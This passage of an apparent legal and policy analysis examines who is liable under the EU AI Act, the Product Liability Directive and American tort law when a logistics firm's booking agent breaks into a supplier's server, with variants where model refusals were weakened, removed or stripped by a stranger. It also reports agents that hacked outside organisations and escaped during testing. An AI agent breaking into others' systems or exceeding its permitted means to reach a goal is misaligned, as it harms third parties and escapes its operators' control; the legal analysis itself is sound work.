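The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Its powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A later amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but left the rules for models in place.

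According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

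The question about monitoring shows how closely the Commission's approach is based on closed models. A developer of open weights can answer it only for the service it runs itself. The same limit makes it hard to meet the duty to report serious incidents, because the developer will often learn of an incident from the press or the victim.

After the summer's agent incidents, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Before ordering such a step, it would usually hold a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments. It can also fine a provider for breaking the underlying rules, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. A recall order would achieve much less against a model whose weights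 are already public.

By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape while a developer is testing them. The Act generally exempts testing before release, according to *New York Times* reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). OpenAI could invoke this exemption for its unreleased research model in the Hugging Face breach, but less easily for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it was already selling. However, the European Commission dates a model's life from the start of its main training run, which suggests that some duties begin well before release. An open-weight developer cannot rely on the exemption for a model whose weights it has already published.

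The Commission may have too few staff to use its powers widely. Uuk reports that the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. A unit that size can question the few companies that train the most capable models, but it cannot investigate every firm that fine-tunes one. Uuk also reports that the German lawmaker Axel Voss has criticised the level of enforcement and the neglect of AI liability.

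### The three variants

The first model has 70 billion parameters and was trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the 10²⁵ threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. It therefore has no systemic risk in the Act's sense unless the Commission designates it or finds that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. If its licence meets the open-source conditions, the developer must have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the training data. The firm has no obligations as a model provider in any variant. This holds in variant B even on the broad reading of the guidelines, because removing refusals does not give the model the high-impact capabilities that systemic risk requires. The Act's separate rules for AI systems may still apply to the firm.

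If the model does have systemic risk, its developer must assess and reduce the risk that people will remove the safeguards, and can be fined if it never tested for this. In variant A, the firm's fine-tuning is still far too small to meet the compute test, and the Commission would be unlikely to call a model fine-tuned for paperwork a new source of systemic risk. It could do so only on the basis of the damage to the safeguards, which the firm had not noticed.

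In variant B, the firm is not a provider under the narrow reading, but under the broad one it may have become a provider by removing the safeguards. Keeping the model in-house would not necessarily change that, because the European Commission counts a model as placed on the market when a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others. A booking agent on which deliveries depend might meet that test. If the firm is a provider, it would have to notify the Commission and reduce the systemic risk, most obviously by restoring the safeguards.

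In variant C the firm changed nothing, so it cannot become a provider by modification. The stranger might become one, either on the broad reading or because they released the stripped copy under a new name. But the Act applies only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and a free, pseudonymous upload may not meet that condition. Even if it does, the Commission would have to find the stranger before fining them. Hugging Face could take the copy down, but it is not the provider.

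The supplier can make little use of this. According to Mätzler, however, the AI Office has set up a complaint tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on models, so a complaint might prompt the Commission to question the developer.

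## The EU AI Act on systems: what firms that build and run agents must do

The logistics firm has few duties under the AI Act's rules on models, because it altered its model too little to become the model's provider. But the Act also regulates AI systems, and agents are normally systems. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically consists of a general-purpose model and an interface, and that the interface makes it a system. The rules on systems hold the firm responsible for the agent it built, even if it did not change the weights. However, most of these rules cover only "high-risk" uses, and the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027.

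### Building an agent and using one

The Act defines a provider of a system much as it defines a provider of a model, except that a firm can also become a provider by putting a system into service under its own name (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*). Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, notes that "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. A firm can therefore become a provider without selling anything. The Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity (quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing).

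Under the AI Act, the logistics firm is both provider and deployer, because it built its agent and runs it in its business. If it had bought a finished booking agent, the seller would be the provider and the firm only a deployer. The Australian who had an agent book his gym classes would not be a deployer, because he was acting privately. The developer of an open-weight model is not normally the provider of the agents that other people build on it, because weights without an interface are not a system.

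Firms that assemble agents for customers have more room to argue about their role under the Act. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sells chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4 under a new name. They class it as a "downstream provider", the Act's term for a firm that integrates a model into a system. They also describe Unique AI, a Swiss company whose platform lets banks and insurers build agents. Unique AI obtained a legal opinion and regards itself as a distributor for most clients, meaning that it only makes other companies' systems available. Its reasons are that it builds on existing commercial products, does not alter the underlying model and excludes high-risk uses. The argument about the model seems weak, because a firm can build a new system around a model without altering it.

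### When someone else takes over the provider's duties

Article 25 determines when a deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives the current text, including this year's amendments. A firm becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, makes a "substantial modification" to one that stays high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. Schnurr gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system and uses it to rank job applicants. The company becomes a provider because recruitment is a high-risk use, even though it has not altered the chat system itself.

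A conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. A change to the system is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen in that assessment and either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's purpose. Unlike the one-third threshold for models, this test does not depend on computing power. Schnurr proposes that official guidance cover fine-tuning on different data, new tools, and changes to safeguards such as filters and guardrails. Removing a model's refusals could therefore well be a substantial modification of a high-risk system.

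The original provider has some influence over who counts as the provider after fine-tuning, because it decides what the assessment covers. If the assessment covers fine-tuning within set limits, the original provider remains the provider when customers fine-tune the system within those limits. If it covers only the version shipped, a customer whose fine-tuning affects compliance becomes the new provider and has to repeat the assessment.

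The original provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must give the new provider technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. It has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Such a statement is easy to make, so suppliers will probably include it routinely.

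Article 25 also covers companies that supply parts of a high-risk system. The provider and its supplier must set out in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. People who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, such as a browser-control tool, are exempt. The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models, so the rule apparently still applies to the developer of a free open-weight model.

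This fits badly with the rules on models, which exempt many open-source developers from preparing documentation for the businesses that build on their work. It is also hard to apply to weights that people download without negotiating a contract. A licence with good documentation might satisfy a lenient regulator, but the text doesn't settle the matter. The uncertainty could be expensive, because the 2026 amendments introduced fines for breaching these information duties.

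### What a firm that runs a high-risk system must do

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives its full text. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

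If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform first the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities.

These duties would address part of what went wrong at the logistics firm, which logged its agent's actions but had nobody overseeing them. They would not necessarily have required a human to approve each step, because Article 26 lets deployers organise their own resources and relies on the oversight measures the provider specifies. This is somewhat circular for a firm that built its own agent, since it writes the instructions it must follow and would report incidents to itself.

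The Act constrains such a firm mainly through its duties as a provider. For a high-risk system, these include managing risks, documenting the system, designing it so that people can oversee it, and making it accurate and robust. A consultant writing for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that deployers often think their own Article 26 duties are the vendor's job. A firm that builds its own agent from downloaded weights has no vendor to rely on.

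### Is the booking agent high-risk?

A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent safety assessment under EU product law. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

Booking loading slots is on neither list. The nearest entry is probably critical infrastructure, which includes safety components used to manage road traffic. But under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a system used solely for automation, efficiency or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A missed loading slot delays a lorry but does not normally endanger anyone.

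The answer could change if the firm also used the agent to recommend drivers for promotion, because evaluating employees is an Annex III purpose. Leaving the final decision to a manager would not necessarily keep the agent from being high-risk. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* points out that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision that a human makes.

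An agent's classification also depends on how the firm describes it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system presented as broadly useful counts as high-risk if its provider does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes the excluded use. The logistics firm avoids this classification if its documents describe a booking tool, but it may have unintentionally built a high-risk system if it offers the same agent to all staff as a general assistant.

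Dividing the work among several agents would not avoid high-risk classification. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidelines require a provider to assess linked agents as a whole, and only separable components that do strictly procedural or preparatory work can stay outside the high-risk class. The guidelines are not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which matter more for modified models.

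### What applies now and what applies later

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. It postponed those rules, including Articles 25 and 26, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| AI literacy and the original Article 5 bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 50 on transparency | 2 August 2026 |
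| New Article 5 bans on sexual material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems under Annex III, including Articles 25 and 26 | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk systems under EU product law, including Articles 25 and 26 | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |

The high-risk rules do not apply to systems already in use on the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This may favour agents built on open weights, since only the firm can change its downloaded copy. A firm could in principle put a high-risk agent into service in November 2027 and run it for years without complying.

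The Omnibus also divides supervision between the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office supervises systems built on a model from the same provider or corporate group, with some exceptions. If a firm builds an agent on another company's model, a national authority normally supervises the firm, while the AI Office supervises the model's developer. An investigation into the logistics agent could therefore involve two regulators, each responsible for part of the evidence.

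The Act imposes few other duties on firms whose agents are not high-risk. Article 4 requires providers and deployers to support their staff's AI literacy, which roughly means that employees should understand the systems they work with. The Omnibus softened this duty and does not require any particular level of knowledge. Article 4 might lead the firm to teach its employees that an agent told to get a slot may try methods nobody intended, but it does not oblige the firm to restrict the agent.

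Article 50 requires providers to design systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with AI. The logistics agent emails warehouse staff, so it should probably identify itself as AI. Article 50 also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, including text. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) endorsed guidelines on these duties in July, which will take effect once the Commission has translated and formally adopted them. These duties would not have protected the supplier, because the agent entered its booking system without dealing with a person.

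Article 5 bans a short list of practices. The Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people the most relevant to agents, and advises that builders may need safeguards to comply. Neither ban covers breaking into a booking system to get a loading slot.

The newest bans, which cover child sexual abuse material and realistic sexual images of people who have not consented, divide responsibility for weak safeguards between provider and deployer. A provider breaches them by releasing a system intended to produce such material. It also breaches them if the system can foreseeably and reproducibly produce the material without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The European Union lists refusal training and filters among possible precautions. It also expects providers to correct reported circumvention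 as far as is reasonable given how they released the system, including as open source. A deployer breaches the bans only by using a system in order to make the material.

The same approach could work for hacking, but it would leave difficult cases. Legislators would have to decide whether fine-tuning away a model's refusals is a "significant technical modification", since a change that takes little compute can still require some skill. A rule based on the deployer's purpose is also too lenient for accidents. The logistics firm would escape responsibility even in variant B, because it removed the safeguards to make the agent more useful, not to break into anything.

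### Does a general agent have an intended purpose?

The Act classifies systems by the purpose their provider intends, but a general agent may do things that neither its provider nor its deployer planned. Schnurr imagines an agent connected to all of a company's information systems that starts contributing to a high-risk task without being told to. Nobody deployed it for that task, so nobody deliberately changed its purpose. He concludes that the part of Article 25 on changes of purpose is "not well-suited" to such systems.

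Schnurr also worries that ordinary use could turn an employer into a provider. Personnel staff might use a general assistant to summarise CVs and then to compare candidates, and it is unclear when their employer becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. If the threshold is low, many businesses would acquire a provider's duties because of what individual employees type. CERRE's members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft contributed support or input to the series in which the paper appeared. They have an interest in this question, but the problem is real regardless.

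The European Commission replies that the Act's existing rules apply to agents without a separate category, because its definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover them. It adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can count towards a finding of systemic risk, and that providers of such models must consider how people will use them in agents. The Commission describes these views as preliminary and is commissioning work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

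The Commission is right that the Act covers agents, but Schnurr's objection is that the Act may put them in the wrong risk class. The draft guidelines on high-risk systems partly address this, because foreseeable uses would count as part of a broadly presented system's purpose. A provider could no longer avoid the high-risk rules by leaving the purpose vague. But it could still clearly and consistently exclude high-risk uses, and if the agent then took on a high-risk task without the deployer's knowledge, the classification problem would remain.

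The logistics example shows a different weakness, because the agent pursues a clear purpose throughout and causes harm through the means it chooses. Even a regulator that knew every agent's true purpose would classify this one as a booking tool and leave it outside the high-risk rules. The rules on models include a duty to consider agentic use, but this helps only if the model has systemic risk, and it applies to the developer, who cannot restrict what the firm's agent does on other websites.

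Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability, proposes sorting agents into five levels by how independently they act. Under this scheme, responsibility moves towards the developers and the firms that build the agents as users lose control. The scheme follows British law on self-driving cars, which shields the person in the car from liability while the car drives itself. A similar classification in the AI Act would cover the logistics agent, which has access to the open web and acts without approval.

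The comparison with cars is less convincing for open-weight models. A passenger cannot rewrite the car's software, but the logistics firm decided how much freedom to give its agent and could have reduced it at any time. If responsibility depended on autonomy, the law would have to distinguish the autonomy a developer made possible from the autonomy a deployer chose to allow.

### The logistics firm in variants A, B and C

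Because the booking agent is not high-risk, the rules on systems treat all three variants alike. The firm must support its staff's AI literacy, avoid the banned practices and comply with Article 50. It does not breach these rules by running an agent without safeguards, human approval or limits on what the agent may do on other companies' websites.

The variants differ only if the agent is high-risk. Suppose the firm also uses the agent to evaluate drivers for promotion and puts it into service in 2028. As the provider, the firm must then assess the whole agent, including its model.

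In variant A, the firm's duties depend on when it fine-tuned the model. If it did so before the assessment, it should have tested the version it intended to run, and checking only paperwork would probably not be enough. If it did so afterwards without having planned to, the weakened safeguards could count as a substantial modification and require a new assessment. Overlooking the damage would not excuse the firm, because the test for a substantial modification concerns the effect on compliance.

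In variant B, the firm knows that it has removed a protection and would have to account for this in its risk management. The Act does not forbid the removal itself. The firm could try to show that system controls make up for the missing refusals. Such controls could include restricting the agent to approved websites and requiring a person to confirm unusual actions, but the firm in the example had neither.

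The outcome in Variant C differs most from the outcome under the rules on models, where the firm was safe because it had altered nothing. As the provider of the agent, the firm is responsible for choosing a stripped copy. It would also need a written agreement with whoever supplied the model, and a stranger using a pseudonym is unlikely to sign one. Downloading the original from its developer would give the firm an identifiable supplier, though the developer might not be willing to negotiate.

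## The EU Product Liability Directive: who pays the victim?

The AI Act lets authorities fine developers and deployers, but it does not give an injured person a right to compensation. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, does. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm that their defective products cause to people, and it now expressly treats software as a product. Only human beings can receive compensation under the Directive, so the supplier in the logistics example cannot, because it is a company.

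The new rules cover products that enter the EU market, or are first used there, after 8 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an overview by the law firm Jones Day, notes that a later substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. It is unclear whether each new download of an older model, such as gpt-oss-120b from 2025, counts as a new product. But if a firm builds an agent on such a model and first runs it in 2027, the agent itself falls under the new rules.

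Member states must turn the Directive into national law by 9 December, and many will be late. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three product liability lawyers, found in September that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria has published a draft, but no government bill was before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. In a country that is late, victims will generally have to sue private companies under the old national law, because a directive binds governments and does not by itself impose duties on companies.

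### Which losses count

The Directive covers three kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data, unless the data serve professional purposes, even in part

A victim who suffers one of these harms can also recover the financial losses that follow from it, such as lost income after an injury. But the directive does not cover financial loss alone, which lawyers call pure economic loss.

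The supplier therefore has no claim under the Directive. A sole trader in its place would have no claim either, despite being a natural person, because the booking system and its data are used for the business and the compensation paid to the other customer is a purely financial loss. The supplier has to rely on national law, usually by arguing that the logistics firm was negligent, and the Directive does not affect such claims.

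ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the Directive does not cover money an agent loses, a limit that can also affect private users. In October, JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear such losses themselves if they gave an agent their login details.

The outcome is different if the victim is a consumer with damaged data. Suppose the supplier also rents storage space to households, and one customer keeps family photographs on its server. The agent corrupts the photographs while breaking in, and the customer pays a specialist to restore them. The customer can claim this cost, however small, unless a free backup was available. An objection that a business was storing the photographs seems weak, because the customer kept them for private purposes. If the agent had only copied the photographs, the customer would have to rely on data protection law, because the Directive does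 not treat a leak as damage to data.

### When an agent or a model is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public at large is entitled to expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how people will foreseeably use the product, what it can learn after release, and which other products people will connect to it. Warnings do not make an unsafe product safe. Many agents can develop unexpected behaviour. According to the recitals, an explanatory preamble that helps courts interpret the articles, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of this remains liable if the behaviour causes harm.

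An agent that breaks into a server to book a loading slot would almost certainly be defective. It is harder to say whether the model inside it is defective too. A weights file does nothing until other software runs it, and the directive does not count mere information, including bare source code, as a product. But it does count AI systems as products, and it defines a component as "any item, whether tangible or intangible" integrated into a product. A court would probably accept a model as a component of an agent, even if it doubted that weights are products by themselves.

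The developer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect safeguards to survive retraining, because no developer can guarantee that they will. The victim could reply that businesses routinely fine-tune open-weight models, so a model that becomes dangerous after training on office paperwork is unsafe in foreseeable use. The victim's argument seems stronger where the safeguards were damaged by accident. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration, but deliberately removing a safeguard is harder to excuse.

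Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. What the particular developer knew is irrelevant to this defence. Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Lanphear and colleagues. It would not help developers much in other countries, because researchers have already published evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards.

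### The possible defendants

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has it made, or markets it under their own name. This includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so the logistics firm is the manufacturer of its booking agent. If the firm had bought a finished agent and only used it, the seller would normally be the manufacturer. The rules appear to cover tools built purely for one's own use, at least for businesses, because they also apply once someone puts a product into service, meaning its first commercial use. Januschewsky, who builds business software, assumes such tools are exempt because they never reach the market.

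The victim can also sue the manufacturer of a defective component. If the model is defective and the Directive applies to its developer, the developer and the logistics firm are jointly and severally liable. Neither can use a contract or licence disclaimer to limit what it owes the victim. The developer can still avoid liability by proving that the agent's defect comes from the firm's design. In the example, the developer would point to the agent's freedom to act without restrictions on other companies' websites.

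Many developers of open-weight models are based outside the EU, and the victim can then also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU, if either exists. A representative appointed under the AI Act might qualify, because the Directive's definition covers anyone with a written mandate to act for the manufacturer in specified tasks. Often there is no importer, because the developer itself makes the model available to Europeans by uploading it.

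The model's host, Hugging Face, is less exposed to liability, even if a court regarded it as a distributor. A distributor is liable only if the victim cannot identify a responsible party in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. If the logistics firm is based in the EU, the customer already knows whom to sue, so a claim against Hugging Face would probably fail.

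### Free models and commercial activity

The Directive exempts free and open-source software "developed or supplied" outside commercial activity. The European Union wants to avoid hampering research and innovation, and reasons that such software does not legally enter the market. Putting software on an open repository does not change this unless the supplier does so in the course of business.

It is debatable whether a model is open-source if its developer publishes only the weights, because the Directive's recitals describe open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may use, alter and redistribute. This matters less than under the AI Act because a product supplied outside commercial activity does not count as placed on the market, whatever its licence. It is harder to decide what makes a free release commercial.

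A developer supplies software commercially if it charges a price or asks for personal data in return, unless it uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. For example, a developer that collects email addresses before each download of its model and uses them for advertising would be supplying the model commercially. Supply by a non-profit organisation is in principle non-commercial.

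A company might give away a model's weights but sell hosting for the same model. The Directive plainly covers the hosted version, because it treats software as a product even when customers only access it through the cloud. Coverage of the downloaded version is less certain. The company can point out that it asks for neither money nor data, and that the exclusion covers software developed *or* supplied outside commercial activity. Read literally, "or" means a non-commercial release is enough for the exclusion to apply, even if the company developed the model for profit.

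The Directive expressly covers products that a business supplies free of charge, including in a sponsoring campaign, because such supply still has "an economic or business character". Free weights can advertise a company's hosting service, attract developers to it and create demand for support. Januschewsky tentatively doubts that a free tool on a company's own website would escape the rules. By the same reasoning, a downloadable model is probably commercial if the company promotes it alongside its hosting service, but courts have not yet decided which free releases count as commercial.

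| How the model reaches the firm | Can the victim sue the model's developer? |
|---|---|
| A hobbyist or university gives it away, with no business purpose | No |
| A company gives it away and sells hosting, and the firm downloads it | Probably, but this is unsettled |
| The same company hosts it for the firm for a fee | Yes, if the model is defective |
| A company sells the download or takes data for marketing | Yes, if the model is defective |

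A firm that builds a free model into a paid product cannot use the exclusion for non-commercial models. If a defect in a non-commercial model causes damage, the firm is liable to the victim and the developer is not. The firm may therefore have to pay for a flaw that it did not create and could not easily have found.

If the developer is also liable, the firm can pay the victim and then seek a share of the compensation from the developer under national law. A small software company can agree with a firm in advance that the firm will not seek this share, but someone who merely downloads a model will rarely have negotiated such an agreement.

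### Altered models

A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Product safety law may define a substantial modification for a particular product. Where it does not, a change must meet two conditions:

1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
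2. It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

This test does not consider computing power. Removing a model's refusals increases the risk and arguably changes its performance, but a careful developer will have foreseen it. Since OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b for dangerous tasks before release, someone who removes that model's refusals could argue that the change was foreseen and therefore not substantial. It would be odd for a modifier to escape liability because the developer was diligent. A court might avoid this result by holding that a risk assessment "foresees" only changes that the manufacturer has planned for and made acceptably safe.

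The developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist at release. Tests in which the original model refused to hack would be good evidence. American courts hear a comparable defence about altered products. However, the developer loses this defence under the Directive if a substantial modification within the developer's control caused the defect. The Directive's definition of control includes authorising or consenting to a modification by someone else. An open licence authorises people to modify the model, so on a literal reading the developer could remain liable for dangerous modifications by strangers.

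Treating every licensed modification as within the developer's control probably goes too far. The EU justifies holding manufacturers liable after sale on the ground that digital technology lets them keep control of their products, and a developer that publishes weights largely gives up that control. Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to an added component merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. A licence that permits modification goes further than that, but the developer still does not approve any particular change. This reading would also protect modifiers, because nobody who makes a licensed modification would become a manufacturer. Courts will more likely look for consent to something specific, such as a fine-tuned version that the developer reviewed or promoted.

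Under the Directive, a manufacturer that can supply updates still counts as controlling the product, and can be liable for failing to supply those needed to keep it safe. The developer of an open-weight model would not be liable merely because a firm ignored a safer version, but it is more likely to be liable if it learns of a serious weakness and publishes nothing.

### Proving the claim

The victim must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, which could be difficult when the evidence is on the defendant's servers. The Directive therefore lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order disclosure. The photographs' owner could use this to get the records that distinguish variants A, B and C. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and they can protect trade secrets. But they can require the defendant to compile new documents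 and present technical evidence in an understandable form.

The Directive's disclosure rules cover disclosure between the claimant and the defendant, but not by third parties. A customer who sues only the logistics firm may therefore be unable to use these rules to obtain the developer's safety tests. Suing the developer too could produce better evidence, but would cost more.

A court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant withholds evidence it must disclose, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The customer would probably rely on obvious malfunction, since booking a loading slot does not normally involve breaking into a server. Law professor Anat Lior makes a similar argument to Axios about a self-driving car that runs a red light, saying that a court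 can infer fault from the circumstances without examining the underlying data.

Once the customer establishes a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. Corrupted files are fairly typical of a break-in. If proof would still be excessively difficult because the case is technically complex, the customer need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The customer does not have to explain how the model works internally. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

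The threshold may vary between countries. Lanphear and colleagues report that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, which could make the presumption easier to obtain. They question whether the Directive allows this, since it generally prohibits national rules stricter or more lenient than its own. Until this is settled, claimants who can choose where to sue may prefer those countries.

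Victims have three years to sue after they learn, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the responsible party. Their rights normally expire ten years after the product was put on the market or into service, but a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The supplier might have gained more from another law, the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022. It would have made claims under national negligence law easier to prove, including claims by companies and for any kind of loss that national law compensates. It would mainly have allowed courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, even before a lawsuit began, and to presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI system did.

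This would have helped the supplier only a little. The booking agent is not high-risk, so the disclosure rule would not have applied. For systems that are not high-risk, a court would have presumed causation only if the claimant would have found it excessively difficult to prove. The supplier would still have had to prove that the firm breached a duty of care, for instance by letting the agent act on other companies' websites without limits or approval. If the supplier proved that, the presumption could have spared it a technical dispute about whether better controls or intact safeguards would have stopped the break-in.

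The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in the European Parliament in which Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI with an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. The comparison is less persuasive now that the Product Liability Directive treats software much like a charger. The bigger gaps concern business victims and purely financial losses. Van Sparrentak also wants the rules to cover AI during development and testing, which would matter for incidents like the Hugging Face breach. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, but that Act does not compensate the supplier.

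### Who pays in variants A, B and C

The supplier has no claim under the Directive in any variant. The customer with the corrupted photographs should be able to recover from the logistics firm whether the firm damaged the safeguards by accident, removed them on purpose or downloaded a stripped copy, because in all three variants it built the defective agent and put it into service. The firm cannot pay less by pointing to the supplier's poor security, because a third party's contribution does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim.

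If the developer released the model commercially, its position varies more across the variants. It is most exposed in variant A, where the customer can argue that the safeguards were defective from the start because ordinary fine-tuning could break them. In variant B, the developer can more convincingly blame the firm's deliberate change. In variant C, it can make much the same argument about the stranger's change. But if tests show that the original model would also have broken in, the defect existed at release and this defence fails in every variant.

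The Directive probably does not cover the stranger in variant C, because they gave the stripped copy away with no apparent business purpose. The firm used that copy in a commercial agent, so it must compensate the customer and cannot use the Directive to recover the money from the stranger.

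## American tort law: the removed machine guard and the stripped model

EU legislation now expressly treats software as a product. American courts settle such questions state by state under tort law, the largely judge-made rules on compensation for wrongful harm. They have only begun to hear claims about AI models, but they have decided many cases in which a machine injured someone after the buyer removed its safety guard. The manufacturer argues in these cases that the machine was safe when sold. An open-weight developer would make the same argument if someone stripped the safeguards from its model.

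### Guards that came off

Gerald Robinson was 17 and had worked at a plastics company for about three weeks when a moulding machine caught his hand in 1971. The machine had a safety gate and could not run while the gate was open. Robinson's employer moulded beads onto a continuous nylon cord and had cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window to let the cord through. Robinson's hand went through the hole. A jury assigned 40% of the liability to the machine's manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, and the rest to the employer.

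New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, dismissed the claim. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co*, Cooke (1980) wrote for the majority that a manufacturer is not liable, in strict liability or in negligence, if someone else substantially alters the product after sale and the alteration causes the injury. Reed-Prentice's staff had seen the holes in identical machines at the factory, and the company had complained about them in a letter while refusing to change its design. Cooke still considered foreseeability irrelevant when a buyer consciously bypasses a safety feature, because otherwise manufacturers would be liable for practically every injury their products cause.

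Judge Fuchsberg dissented. The machine could not make beads on a cord unless somebody cut the gate, and the employer had repeatedly asked for a safer design. According to an expert, a $200 control that kept both of the operator's hands busy would have solved the problem on the $28,000 machine. Fuchsberg is persuasive on these facts, since few manufacturers know so exactly what a customer will do. But the majority's rule, often called the substantial modification defence, remains the law in New York.

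The court soon limited the defence. Pablo Lopez was operating a forklift without its overhead guard, which his employer had removed, when a roll of paper fell on his head and left him quadriplegic. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1985), the New York Appellate Division ruled that a jury should decide what uses the manufacturer had intended, because the guard came off easily and the forklift was more versatile without it. The New York Court of Appeals upheld that ruling in *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1986), citing evidence that the manufacturer had purposely made the forklift usable without its guard. Lopez still had to convince a jury that the design was unsafe.

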